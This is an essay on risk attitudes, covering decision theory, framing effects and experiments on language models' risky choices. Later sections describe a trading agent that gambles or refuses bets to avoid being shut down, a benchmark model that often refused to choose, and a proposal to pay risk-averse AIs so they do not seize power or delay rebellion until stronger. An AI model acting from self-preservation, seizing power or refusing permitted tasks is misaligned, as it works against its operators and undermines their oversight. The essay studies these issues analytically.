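Buchak's theory rules out a switch caused only by wording, because its formula contains only outcomes and their probabilities. The saver's two brochures describe the same accounts, so she must rank the accounts the same way both times. The theory also rules out preferring a dominated gamble, since a higher chance of a better outcome can never lower a gamble's value.

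In *What Is Risk Aversion?*, Stefánsson and Bradley (2019) agree that expected utility theory confuses a dislike of risk with a declining desire for more of a good. But they object to adding a separate risk function because it treats risk attitudes as something other than desires. In their account, people have desires about chances themselves, just as they do about money. Someone who chooses A and D may care more about cutting the chance of getting nothing from 1% to zero than from 90% to 89%.

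Expected utility theory rules this out by making the value of a chance proportional to its size. It also assumes that the value of a prize someone has won doesn't depend on how likely they were to win it. In an earlier paper, Stefánsson and Bradley test this assumption with the example of a lottery winner who learns that the chance of winning was only one in ten billion. If the winner can reasonably care about that, the assumption fails.

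Their theory also covers the fourfold pattern, and it treats the dislike of unknown odds in Ellsberg's urn as the same kind of desire. But it attaches desires to what a statement describes, so two statements that describe exactly the same chances must be equally desirable. The drawback is that if people may want anything from chances, almost any choice between different gambles becomes acceptable, so the theory needs something like Broome's rule to limit it.

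| Shift | Expected utility | Buchak's risk weights | Desires about chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling to reach a real survival threshold | Permits | Permits | Permits |
| Choosing A over B, but D over C | Forbids | Permits | Permits |
| The fourfold pattern | Forbids | Permits | Permits |
| Choosing one bet but pricing the other higher | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids |
| Switching because of wording alone | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids |

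The last two rows assume that preferences are complete and that the wording carries no information. Counting regret as part of the outcome could also change some of these verdicts.

### Showing people the conflict

Savage himself chose the equivalents of A and D. After thinking about the tickets, he changed his second choice and wrote, "I have corrected an error". Researchers have since tested whether other people also see their violations of the axioms as errors.

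In *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974), Paul Slovic and Tversky showed people an argument against whichever choices they had made and let them choose again. Violations of independence remained the most common pattern. The study had only 29 participants and used imaginary money. But *Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) reports that Steven Humphrey and a co-author later found the same persistence with modern methods.

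In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) reached a conclusion closer to Savage's. They showed 110 participants, mostly students, six axioms written as simple rules and asked whether they wanted each rule to make choices for them. About 85% said yes, compared with about 10% for rules that required the opposite. Participants then chose between real lotteries, and those who wanted a rule broke it about as often as those who didn't. When Nielsen and Rehbeck pointed out these conflicts, people changed their lottery choices to fit the rule in 47% of cases, gave up the rule in 13% and changed neither in 37%.

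The result for independence was weaker. People changed their lotteries in 34% of cases, gave up the rule in 16% and left the conflict unresolved in 47%. In an online version with 500 people, participants were as willing to change their choices to fit the opposite of independence as to fit independence (31% for both). That looks more like confusion, or a habit of obeying rules, than agreement with the axiom.

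Bayle and colleagues reanalysed the data one axiom at a time. They found good evidence that people regard violations as mistakes for only two of the six axioms. One was transitivity, and the other requires that someone who picks an option from three should still pick it when one of the rejected options is removed. They replicated the second result with 451 new participants, although the effects were smaller. They suggest that people may not recognise violations of the more complicated axioms even when someone points them out.

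Herweg and colleagues changed the design in three ways. They left out the absurd rules, which might have made the sensible ones look better than they were. They used lotteries in which regret gave people a reason to break an axiom, and they let everyone revise all their choices. Nearly 70% of the violations they could classify clearly were intentional, meaning that people kept the choice and ended up rejecting the axiom. This percentage may not apply to violations in general, because the researchers picked lotteries likely to provoke regret. But the result does show that the reasons people are considering affect which axioms they accept.

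None of these experiments tested invariance to wording. Kahneman and Tversky wrote in 1984, without giving figures, that people who see their conflicting answers to the disease problem are puzzled and wish to be consistent. In two experiments Deborah Frisch published in 1993, 69% and 47% of the people who had answered two versions of a problem differently said they should have treated them alike.

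McKenzie and colleagues asked people to rate, from −3 to 3, how reasonable it was to answer the two versions differently. Those who had switched gave an average of 1.3, and the others 0.1. Reading arguments for and against invariance made almost no difference. People may have been defending answers they had just given, so these ratings aren't strong evidence that switching is reasonable. But they undermine the claim that people who switch generally wish they hadn't.

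### Preferences that people construct as they choose

People may struggle to say which of their answers was a mistake because they had no settled preference before someone asked. Lichtenstein and Slovic's work on choices and prices helped inspire the view that people construct many of their preferences while answering, using whatever the question makes prominent.

In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked students whether they would buy various products for a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay. Those with higher numbers gave much higher prices, but nearly everyone valued the better of two wines above the other. Later replications have often found a weaker effect of the digits. The students seemed to value products consistently relative to one another, while the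 overall level of their prices was partly arbitrary. This resembles the evidence that people keep their rank from cautious to bold while the amount of risk they accept changes with the question.

If people construct a preference on the spot, they can give two conflicting answers without misreporting a hidden true preference. But they can still construct it badly, by misreading the options or forgetting something they care about. Many participants in Oprea's experiment seem to have made such mistakes when they valued boxes with no risk in them. McKenzie and colleagues argue that once people have given an arbitrary answer, carrying it forward to similar choices protects them from combinations of choices that leave them worse off. An investor who could have settled on either 40% or 60% in shares does better to pick one than to switch whenever the wording changes and pay a fee each time.

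### Which choice to change

Savage made his choices consistent by keeping the certain prize and changing his second choice to the safer gamble. He could also have kept his second choice and given up the certain prize. The independence axiom permits choosing the safer option both times or the riskier option both times, so it was no reason for him to become more cautious rather than bolder.

The saver with two brochures is in the same position. Always taking the account that will hold £12,000 would satisfy invariance, and so would always taking the even chance of £5,000 or £20,000. To decide between them, she has to think about what the money is for. If she needs £10,000 for a deposit, only the safe account guarantees it, so her answer to the second brochure was the mistake. If she needs £18,000 and a smaller sum would be of little use, only the risky account can provide it, so she should change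 her answer to the first brochure. If she has no such need and no preference, she could toss a coin, keep to the result and still be consistent.

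## Whose risk attitude an AI system should act on

A saver who gives conflicting answers to two brochures can settle on one answer when making the decision, but if an AI system will make the decision, someone has to choose beforehand which answer it should act on.

Suppose a fault is spreading through an operator's 600 servers. An AI agent can isolate 200 of them, which is certain to save those and lose the rest, or attempt a repair that has a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and otherwise saves none. When the agent reports that isolation will save 200 servers, the operator chooses isolation. When the agent reports, for an identical fault, that isolation will lose 400 servers, the operator chooses the repair.

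A developer might try to turn these choices into a setting by assuming that keeping x servers has a utility of x^r. The operator is risk-averse if r is below 1 and risk-seeking if it is above 1. Choosing isolation requires

200^r > ⅓ × 600^r

Dividing both sides by 200^r gives 1 > 3^r / 3, which is true only if r is below 1. Choosing the repair reverses the inequality and requires r to be above 1, so no single value of r explains both choices. If r is exactly 1, the two plans are equally good, so either choice is permitted, but r doesn't explain why one was chosen over the other.

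### Learning from past choices

The risk attitude an algorithm infers for this operator depends on which reports are in the records. The algorithm will fit a cautious setting if all the reports describe servers kept, and a bold setting if they all describe servers lost. If the records contain equal numbers of each, an algorithm that allows for random mistakes will settle on r = 1. It will treat the operator as risk-neutral and erratic, although anyone who knew the wording could have predicted every choice.

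The developer could add the wording as an input. The predictions would then be accurate, but the agent would reproduce the framing effect. If the agent also writes the reports, its choice of words will determine which plan the operator approves.

More records won't solve this, because they can't show which answer the operator would stand by after seeing both descriptions. As with the saver's two accounts, it would help more to ask what the servers are for and how many the service needs in order to run.

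A more accurate theory of choice has the same limit. In *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how robots that move among people could learn what those people value when collisions are rare but serious. They compared an algorithm that assumes people follow expected utility theory with one that assumes they follow cumulative prospect theory. In preliminary experiments with preferences from risk-sensitive users, the prospect-theory version's errors about what the users valued were substantially less serious. Such an algorithm could also fit both server choices by measuring outcomes from zero servers in one case and from 600 in the other. It would describe the operator better, but it would not give a reason to prefer either plan.

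### The moral proxy problem

So far the agent has acted for one operator, but a developer may choose one policy for thousands of users. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, Thoma asks on whose behalf such a system makes its decisions, and calls this the moral proxy problem. The system might act for a "low-level" agent, such as the owner of a self-driving car, who would otherwise have faced the decision alone, or for a "high-level" agent, such as a designer or regulator, who can control many systems at once.

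In one of Thoma's cases, an automated rescue centre can send a team to only one of two accidents. At Accident 1, the team will certainly save one person. At Accident 2, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and will otherwise save nobody. A system that maximises the expected number of lives saved will choose Accident 2, where the expected number is 1.5. Thoma thinks that many people would choose Accident 1 and that this choice would be neither irrational nor immoral. She thinks the same if the chance of saving three is only 34%, which gives Accident 2 an expected number of 1.02, still slightly higher than Accident 1's.

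Suppose a designer has to choose one policy for 100 independent emergencies of this kind. Always choosing Accident 1 saves exactly 100 people. Always choosing Accident 2 saves 150 on average, and there is only about a 0.04% chance that it saves fewer than 100, which happens if the team succeeds 33 times or fewer. This is the same as the chance of losing money on a hundred of Samuelson's bets, because each choice of Accident 2 saves either two more people or one fewer than Accident 1 would. Thoma concludes that always choosing Accident 1 would be unreasonably cautious.

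This conclusion depends on how large the advantage is. If the chance of saving three people is 34%, always choosing Accident 2 has about a 46% chance of saving fewer than 100 people in 100 emergencies. It would take about 27,000 emergencies, more than most rescue services will ever face, to bring the chance of doing worse than the safe policy down to 1%.

Thoma's other case involves a self-driving car on a British dual carriageway. A pedestrian is stumbling at the side of the road ahead, and a car with two people in it is approaching from behind in the next lane. Staying in lane has a 0.3% chance of killing the pedestrian, and changing lanes has a 0.1% chance of killing both people in the other car. The expected number of deaths is 0.003 for staying and 0.002 for changing lanes. Thoma thinks many people would stay in lane to rule out killing two people.

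Over 100,000 independent situations like this, always staying in lane kills 300 people on average, with about a 0.14% chance of killing fewer than 250. Always changing lanes kills 200 on average, with about a 0.7% chance of killing more than 250. Many drivers might prefer that their own car stay in lane, but always doing so would almost certainly kill more people.

In these cases, the driver faces one decision and the designer faces 100,000, so they can have different risk attitudes without the inconsistency Samuelson accused his colleague of. The car can't act on both attitudes, because it must either change lanes or stay.

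### Arguments for the user and for the designer

One argument for following the user's risk attitude is that if the law or the public will blame a car's owner for a death, it seems unfair to program the car in a way that makes sense only across thousands of cars. The owner may also have been in the car and will have to live with the memory. Another argument is that reasonable people disagree about risk, so companies and governments should not impose one answer. On this view, cars should come with adjustable risk settings.

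The main argument for the designer's perspective is that the designer decides for every car. To program cautious cars, the designer would have to ignore the extra deaths that the policy will almost certainly cause. Thoma also draws on an argument about luck by Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin. Two people may buy the same car, and only one may ever encounter a stumbling pedestrian. It seems unfair to blame that owner alone, so responsibility should fall on a larger group, such as all the owners or the company.

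The designer's perspective also has drawbacks. It gives companies or governments control over decisions that individuals used to make, and the systems will sometimes choose in ways their users would reject even after careful thought. Thoma doesn't think either perspective is obviously right and suggests that the answer may vary with context.

Contexts differ in who bears the risk. A saver who wants a cautious portfolio gives up her own money, so the case for following her wishes is strong. In Thoma's two cases, the people who may die are strangers to the user. Suppose one person is trapped at Accident 1 and three at Accident 2, and you know only that you are equally likely to be any of the four. You have a one-in-four chance of rescue if the team goes to Accident 1 and a three-in-eight chance if it goes to Accident 2. This is a reason to choose Accident 2, even if the choice arises only once,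 whatever the user's attitude to risk.

### When copies of a model fail together

Thoma explicitly assumes that the emergencies are independent. But 100 rescue centres that run the same model share its flaws, just as one slump could affect all 23 managers' projects. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the model misjudges accidents of this type, so that a team sent to Accident 2 succeeds 25% of the time. Otherwise the team succeeds 56.25% of the time. A single trip still has a 50% chance of success, and the policy still saves 150 people on average, but the chance that it saves fewer than 100 rises from 0.04% to about 19%.

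In the extreme case, all 100 trips succeed or fail together. The designer then chooses between saving 100 people for certain and an even chance of saving 300 or nobody. This is the original dilemma on a larger scale, so if caution was reasonable for one emergency, it seems reasonable here too.

The lane-changing policy is vulnerable in the same way. If a flaw in the software makes every car underestimate the speed of traffic behind it, the chance of a fatal crash when changing lanes might be 0.2% instead of 0.1%. On average, 400 people would then die under the policy, compared with 300 if the cars stayed in lane.

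Shared failures weaken the argument for risk neutrality without strengthening the argument for leaving the decision to users. An owner can't see that every other car has the same flaw, while a designer can look for it before release. The designer can also release a system in stages and check the early results. If the rescue model has misjudged Accident 2, the first 40 trips should produce about 10 successes instead of 22 or 23. Staged release works less well for rare events, because 1,000 lane changes would produce only one or two fatal crashes on average whether or not the flaw exists.

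### A proxy or a tool with limits

*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024), written for the research organisation Rethink Priorities with funding from OpenAI, describes two ways to design an agent. A proxy copies its user's risk attitude as closely as possible. With off-the-shelf tools, the developer sets or tightly limits each tool's risk attitude, and the user chooses from a menu of them.

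They model the menu on a set of investment portfolios from the broker Charles Schwab. In a hypothetical calculation for 1970 to 2014, a conservative portfolio with 30% in shares turned $10,000 into about $390,000, with a maximum loss of 14%. An aggressive one with 80% in shares turned it into about $892,000, with a maximum loss of 44%. Customers can choose a portfolio without describing their attitude to risk, and the menu includes none made up entirely of shares.

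The choice between a proxy and a tool depends partly on why people care about risk. If an adviser secretly gambles a cautious client's retirement savings and wins, she has lost nothing as long as her caution is only a way of getting money, but he has harmed her if she also cares about not having her savings put at risk. A proxy suits someone who cares about risk in itself, as well as an agent that writes emails or negotiates in the user's name. A tool may be enough for someone who cares only about results.

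A developer who doesn't know a user's attitude to risk still has to choose a default. Buchak argues that we should assume the most cautious attitude within reason. In her example, a carpool driver finds that the back seatbelts are broken. The driver would need the passengers' permission to set off without working seatbelts, but not to repair them first and arrive late. Clatterbuck and colleagues reply that too much caution can harm people by depriving them of good outcomes. A developer who treats a missed gain as less serious than an equal loss has already adopted a risk-averse attitude on the user's behalf.

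### What to ask users

An AI system that acts as a proxy for its user needs evidence about the user's risk attitude. Clatterbuck and colleagues compare several kinds of evidence, relying partly on research that shows how much the method used to elicit a risk attitude affects the result.

| Evidence | Their assessment |
|---|---|
| The user's rating of their general willingness to take risks | Fairly reliable, but coarse |
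| The user's memories of particular decisions | Prone to forgetting and to flattering answers |
| Records of the user's real decisions | Closest to what the agent will do, but may omit the options the user rejected |
| Averages for people of the same age, sex or background | A useful starting point, but may stereotype the user |
| The user's choices between imaginary lotteries | Too dependent on the method, stakes and context to recommend |

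One proposal is for an AI agent to start by asking users to rate their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10, then sort them into five groups. An AI travel agent might tell people who answer 0 or 1 to get to the airport six hours before an international flight, people who answer 4 to 6 three hours before, and people who answer 9 or 10 one hour before. It would then adjust to each user's bookings and comments, but would not apply what it learned about travel to investments or health.

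They also want developers to rule out reckless settings, explain who is responsible for what, and publish each tool's results. For a travel agent, the results might include how many flights its users missed and how long they waited at airports. They think a menu of tools may serve users better than trying to copy each person exactly.

The 0-to-10 risk question is a sensible start, but an answer of 5 doesn't determine how many hours to allow at the airport. The developer chooses that number, say three, and so sets much of the risk attitude that the agent will act on. Published results would at least let users see whether the number suits them.

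Later evidence is more favorable to lottery choices. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026), 267 Americans chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. The researchers gave each person's choices to one copy of Claude Opus 4.5, a model from Anthropic, and the written instructions to another. Both copies then predicted the person's choices in 13 new pairs. The copy with the past choices was right 74% of the time, and the copy with the instructions 71%. With only two past choices, the model predicted as accurately as it did with the instructions.

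The problem seems to lie in how people write their instructions, because instructions written by an AI model worked about as well as the past choices. People who often made choices like Allais's, which break the independence axiom, were harder to predict by either method, especially from their own instructions.

Participants also couldn't tell which method suited them. Past choices worked better for about half, instructions for a quarter, and the two tied for the rest. When they had to pick one of the two agents to choose for them, they picked the more accurate one no more often than by chance.

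These results contradict Clatterbuck and colleagues less than they seem to. The lotteries in the experiment could affect people's pay, and the new pairs of lotteries closely resembled the old ones. A few lottery choices may predict similar lottery choices well but still be a poor guide to how someone would handle a mortgage or a failing server.

### Setting a risk attitude deliberately

A menu of tools is possible only if developers can give a model the risk attitude they intend. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tried to do this so that an agent with harmful goals would prefer a modest, reliable payment for cooperating with people over a risky attempt to seize much more. They chose this risk attitude for safety rather than to match any user's preferences.

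They wrote a short description of a risk-averse character and specified constant absolute risk aversion, under which the agent's existing wealth doesn't affect its choices. The utility function was

u(x) = −e^(−0.01x)

where x is in dollars. This makes an even chance of $100 or nothing worth about $38. They then trained each of four models to respond as a copy of the same model did with the description in its instructions.

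Two models from Google's Gemma family came close to matching the copies, but two from Alibaba's Qwen family improved much less. In the Gemma models, caution about money carried over strongly to decisions about computing time, but more weakly to decisions about lives or a user's money. The larger Gemma model was too cautious on every question that tested for the intended degree of risk aversion. All four models also showed a stronger preference for immediate rewards, which nobody had intended. A developer who sets a risk attitude this way would need to test it in each area where the model will be used.

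Operators can also choose among existing models. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, propose profiling each model by its average caution, how much that caution varies between areas, and how sharply the model switches between a sure option and a gamble. They found that newer models tended to be closer to risk-neutral. Claude Opus 5 was more risk-averse than other leading models, and its successor, Opus 5.5, very often refused to choose. All the gambles in the study had even odds, so the profiles are little help in predicting how a model would treat a small chance of disaster.

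If most models are close to risk-neutral, they already choose as Thoma thinks a high-level agent would, no matter who is using them. Users may also have few risk attitudes to choose from among the available models. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) reports that people's risk attitudes vary widely, while those of the models it tested cluster near the human average. An unusually cautious or bold user might therefore find no model that suits them without further adjustment.

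### When users approve more over time

An agent could also keep learning from what its user approves. The best data on this come from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which used to ask permission before each action by default. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times let it act without asking in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people with about 750 sessions.

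It would be easy to conclude that experience makes people bolder, but a change in beliefs could produce the same pattern. Suppose a harmful action would cost a user £100, and checking an action takes 10p worth of her time and always reveals any harm. If she is risk-neutral, she should check whenever

chance of harm × £100 > £0.10

At first she thinks 1 in 200 actions is harmful, so each unchecked action costs her 50p on average, and she checks. If she gives that estimate as much weight as 200 observations, 1,800 harmless actions will lower it to 1 in 2,000. An unchecked action now costs her 5p on average, so she stops checking, even though her attitude to risk hasn't changed.

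Anthropic suggests that part of the increase comes from growing trust and part from users changing the default settings to suit themselves. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Many of them had apparently stopped approving each step and were watching for problems instead, which suggests they still cared about risk. The people who reach 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start than those who gave up early.

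Inattention is another explanation. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of requests to carry out an action but rejected 39% of the agent's plans. People may reject a plan because it is poor rather than dangerous, so this gap doesn't measure caution alone. Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused it about 17% of the time early in a session, but only about 5% of the time after 50 or more requests.

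The testers had learned nothing in those sessions to suggest that dangerous commands were harmless, so a drop this fast looks more like fatigue than a change in belief or risk attitude. They weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so the rates may be worse than in ordinary use. Anthropic also published the figures to support auto mode, a feature that replaces most requests for permission with an automated check. When auto mode is on, a user's silence is even weaker evidence of what risks they accept.

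Neither dataset includes users' own estimates of the danger, so neither can show that anyone's risk attitude changed. To test this directly, researchers could tell new and experienced users the same chance of harm and the same cost, then compare how many in each group approve the action. If experienced users still approved more often, a change in risk attitude would be a more plausible explanation.

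A user may approve an agent's actions because she believes a particular task is safe, not because she likes risk, and that belief may not apply to other tasks. Someone who has learned that an agent rarely damages code has learned little about how well it handles payments. If the agent treats her approvals as evidence of a general taste for risk, it may gamble with her money. Her belief about the code may also be wrong. If 1 action in 1,000 is harmful, about 74% of people who watch 300 actions will see no harmful ones. An operator can guard against both problems by extending an agent's permissions one area at a time and telling users the measured failure rate before they agree.

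## How AI models' own risky choices shift

An operator might hand decisions to an AI model hoping it will choose consistently. Many models can calculate expected values quickly, which could help them do so. But they also learned from text written by people, whose choices change with the wording, so the models' choices may change with it too.

### Models that calculate first

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave three pairs of gambles to 20 language models and 360 Americans. They varied the order of the options and used both gains and losses. Some versions stated the odds, such as a 70% chance of $100, while others listed 20 or 100 past results, so the reader had to infer the odds.

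The models fell into two groups. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem step by step before answering, mostly chose the option with the higher expected value. The choices of GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had correlations between 0.86 and 1 with those of a chooser who always picks that option. Changing the order of the options or switching from gains to losses made little difference to them. Conversational models, such as GPT-4.1, had correlations below 0.5 and responded strongly to both changes. By Ge and colleagues' measure, the switch to losses affected conversational models more than it affected people.

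That measure differs from the one used for the disease problem. For each pair of options A and B, it is

consistency = 1 − |share choosing A for gains − share choosing B for losses|

A chooser who takes A for gains and B for losses therefore gets a perfect score. Someone who maximises expected value should switch this way, since turning every gain into an equal loss reverses which option is better, but people who are cautious about gains and bold about losses switch too. For example, the answers to Kahneman and Tversky's question about 3,000 and 4,000 pounds would score 0.88 (1 − |0.80 − 0.92|). People may have looked consistent in this experiment because of the reflection effect, so the experiment is weak evidence that they resist framing better than conversational models do.

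When the models had to infer the odds from past results, all the leading ones followed expected value less closely, while people followed it more closely. The shift was modest for reasoning models and dramatic for conversational models. An agent that reads server logs or sales records also has to infer the odds, so its choices may be less consistent at work than in a test that states them.

Ge and colleagues also compared open models with and without training in mathematical reasoning, and this training seemed to account for the difference between the two groups. However, calculating helps only when the result favours one option. In the disease problem, both programmes save 200 people on average, so a model that works this out still has to choose between them on some other basis.

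### The disease problem with more to read

Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, tested six models on four problems of this kind, involving an outbreak, a reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire. Each problem put 600 units at risk and offered a choice between a safe option that saved a third of them and a gamble that saved all or none. In some runs, the model could first open at most two, three or four of seven information cards on subjects such as cost, timing and the worst case.

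The table shows how many percentage points more often each model chose the safe option when the scenario described gains than when it described losses.

| Model | No cards | 2 cards | 3 cards | 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |

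Without cards, every model had a larger gap than the 22 to 26 points typical of people. The full experiment, with 11,519 choices, also included paraphrases of the scenarios. Depending on the model, the gap without cards differed by 7 to 50 points between wordings, so a test with only one wording can be badly misleading.

The cards seem to help, but most of them gave reasons against the gamble. The models already chose the safe option 83% to 100% of the time when the scenario described gains, so more reasons for caution could mainly affect the loss version. The gap between the two versions would then shrink even if the models were just as sensitive to wording. Cards that favoured both options equally would be a fairer test. The prompt without cards also had a different format, which may account for part of the initial drop.

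For GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, most of the remaining gap came from the outbreak problem described in terms of deaths. Their training data may have included the famous original version of this problem, or the models may have responded to the explicit mention of deaths.

All six models had to answer without a reasoning step, which Chandramouli and Gernand switched off for Gemini. The models are also older than the leading ones of late 2026. The results are therefore a reason for caution about quick answers from cheaper models, but little evidence of what a current reasoning model would do.

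### Advice that no calculation settles

Reasoning models respond to wording when they give advice. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) wrote 240 scenarios about health, money, careers and legal disputes in which someone is considering a risky step. One version of a scenario might give a 60% chance of a good outcome, and the other a 40% chance of not achieving it. Seven models had to answer yes, no or uncertain.

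The answer changed with the wording in 32% of cases. The rate was 63% for GPT-4o-mini, 33% for GPT-5, 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 33% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the reasoning models that Ge and colleagues had found to be steady. The results probably differ because Ge and colleagues' gambles had payoffs in dollars, while a decision about surgery or a career has no agreed payoffs from which to calculate an expected value.

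Models switched between yes and no in only 0.6% of cases, and 98% of the changes were to or from "uncertain". Most often, a model was uncertain when it read about the chance of success and said no when it read about the chance of failure. A patient could still make a different decision as a result, since they may be less likely to seek a second opinion after a "no" than after an "uncertain".

A person's wording may carry information. Someone who asks about a 40% chance of failure may be more worried than someone who asks about a 60% chance of success, and an adviser might reasonably answer them differently. An operator who wants the same odds to produce the same advice can convert every probability to a standard form before the model answers. In a smaller test with three models, this reduced changes in the advice from 34% to 7%.

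Wording can matter even more when the outcome depends on what others choose. In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026), 82 models voted for A or B. Anyone who chose A would survive, while those who chose B would die unless B won enough votes. Models chose B in 4% of trials when the prompt stressed that A guaranteed their own survival, and in 69% when it stressed that everyone would survive if most people chose B. The second prompt did not explicitly state that A was always safe, so missing facts may explain part of the difference, as they do in the disease problem. The vote also tests willingness to cooperate as well as attitude to risk.

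### Changes that don't show in the choice

The wording of a choice can affect a model without changing which option it chooses. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) describes a test of Jev, a decision model that reports a probability for each option. Jev chose the certain outcome in all 500 trials that described gains and in 485 of 500 that described losses. But it gave the risky option a probability about 34 percentage points higher when the trial described losses. In an edited version of the scenario, describing losses lowered that probability by about 11 points.

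Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, explain how this can happen. A language model gives each possible answer a score. If only A and B are possible, with scores a and b, the chance that it answers A is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)/τ))

where τ, the temperature, controls how random the answers are. Suppose τ is 1 and A's score is 2 points higher, so the model chooses A 88% of the time. If a change in layout cuts the lead by 1 point, it still chooses A 73% of the time. But if A had started only 0.5 points ahead, the same change would reduce its share from 62% to 38%.

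Buchanan and Foster asked 12 models to choose between investments described by their average return and how much the return varied. All 12 were risk-averse, but how much depended on the developer. They ranked the investments consistently and rejected clearly inferior ones. But changing an option's place on the list, or adding a third option that was worse than one of the others, could change the strength of their preferences. A test with only easy choices would miss this. The models had to answer with a single token (a word or part of one), so they did not reason first.

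### Alignment training, roles and feelings

In *AI as Decision-Maker*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) measured the risk attitudes of 50 models with five methods, repeating each question 100 times. Each model was fairly consistent across methods and sums of money, though models from the same family could differ widely. This is compatible with the framing results because, as with people, some models can reliably take more risk than others even when a change of wording shifts how much risk they all take.

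Ouyang and colleagues then trained five models, including GPT-4o, to be more helpful, harmless and honest, a common form of alignment training. A 10% increase in a model's ethics score reduced its appetite for risk by 2% to 8%. The models remained more cautious even when prompted to be bold. The training also affected tasks that did not involve gambles. When the models forecast companies' investment from their earnings calls, heavy alignment training made the forecasts too low, although lighter training sometimes improved them.

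The experiment shows that training can change a model's risk attitude as a side effect, but the five models tested are old. Mikaelson and colleagues found that newer models tend to be closer to risk-neutral, so alignment training evidently doesn't make each generation more cautious than the last.

An assigned role can also change a model's choices. When Dhoot and colleagues described a risk-averse character in the instructions, all four models adopted it readily. But the role disappears if someone removes those instructions, which is one reason to train it into the model. Training worked better when the description said what kind of agent the model was ("I am risk-averse") than when it gave procedures to follow.

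The evidence on feelings is less direct. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked models to rate how gains and losses of up to £12 would feel. Most models rated gains more strongly than equal losses when they rated one amount at a time, which is the opposite of loss aversion. In the two models tested further, this tendency largely disappeared when they rated many amounts together.

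The ratings did not reliably explain the models' choices. Most of the models, including GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.3, usually took the option with the higher expected value, and when the expected values were equal, they usually took the sure option. Estimates of loss aversion ranged from 0.88 to 1.59, well below Tversky and Kahneman's 2.25 for people. Marks and Vollberg did not test emotional prompts, so their results can't show whether a model would choose more cautiously for a frightened user than for a calm one.

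### Agents that can run out of resources

An agent's risk taking can also change for a good reason, as it does for an animal that must find enough food to survive the night. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that must stop when their resources run out. It shows that this limit can make a rational agent more cautious or more reckless than the person it works for wants.

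Suppose an operator gives a trading agent £400 and will shut it down at midnight unless it has £800. The agent can stake the £400 on a double-or-nothing bet with a 45% chance of winning. The bet returns £360 on average, so the operator loses £40 on average. But the agent will be shut down if it refuses, so it should bet if its goal depends on continuing to trade.

Now suppose the agent has £100, must stop if it loses everything, and expects to earn another £300 if it keeps running. It can take a bet with an even chance of winning £150 or losing its £100. The bet is worth £25 on average, but losing would also mean missing out on the £300, so the agent refuses. The operator would rather it accepted, because the operator could start another agent the next morning.

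In both cases, the agent's run can end while the operator carries on. The agent is responding correctly to its incentives, so training it to ignore wording would not help. The operator would have to change those incentives, for example by removing the midnight target or by counting any replacement's earnings as part of the agent's goal. Jarne Ornia and colleagues propose their own ways of reducing these shifts.

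### Making AIs risk-averse on purpose

In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill propose training AIs to be risk-averse about the resources they control, such as money and computing power. An AI with goals its developers never intended might try to seize power, but if it were risk-averse, people might be able to pay it to cooperate instead.

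Suppose the AI thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of success, which would give it almost unlimited resources, and that failure would leave it with nothing. It also thinks there is a 51% chance that people will keep a promise to pay it. Its utility from wealth of w dollars is

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

The AI's utility can never exceed 1, however rich it becomes, so rebellion has an expected utility of about 0.5. A promise of x dollars has an expected utility of 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)), which is greater than 0.5 once x is above about $393. Spread over time, this comes to about 10 cents a day. A risk-neutral AI with the same beliefs would demand more than 98% of what it could gain by rebelling.

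The necessary payments are so small that people could promise far more and build a record of paying. They could also pay an AI to reveal its real goals or to do safety research. Thornley and MacAskill think risk aversion about resources should be easier to train than obedience, because a developer can calculate the correct answer to any gamble with stated odds. The plan could still work if the AI's other goals turned out wrong, as long as it stayed risk-averse.

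The formula gives the AI constant absolute risk aversion, so it would refuse 100 of Samuelson's bets just as it would refuse one. It would also prefer a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of the whole universe. Thornley and MacAskill accept that this seems unwise but argue that the preference is consistent and that an AI would have no obvious reason to abandon it.

The plan depends on the AI thinking that payment is more likely than a successful rebellion. If it is 95% sure of winning and only 90% sure of being paid, no sum will persuade it. A cautious AI might also put off rebelling until it is stronger. Thornley and MacAskill therefore want to make the deals early, so that less powerful AIs can help make later AIs safe.

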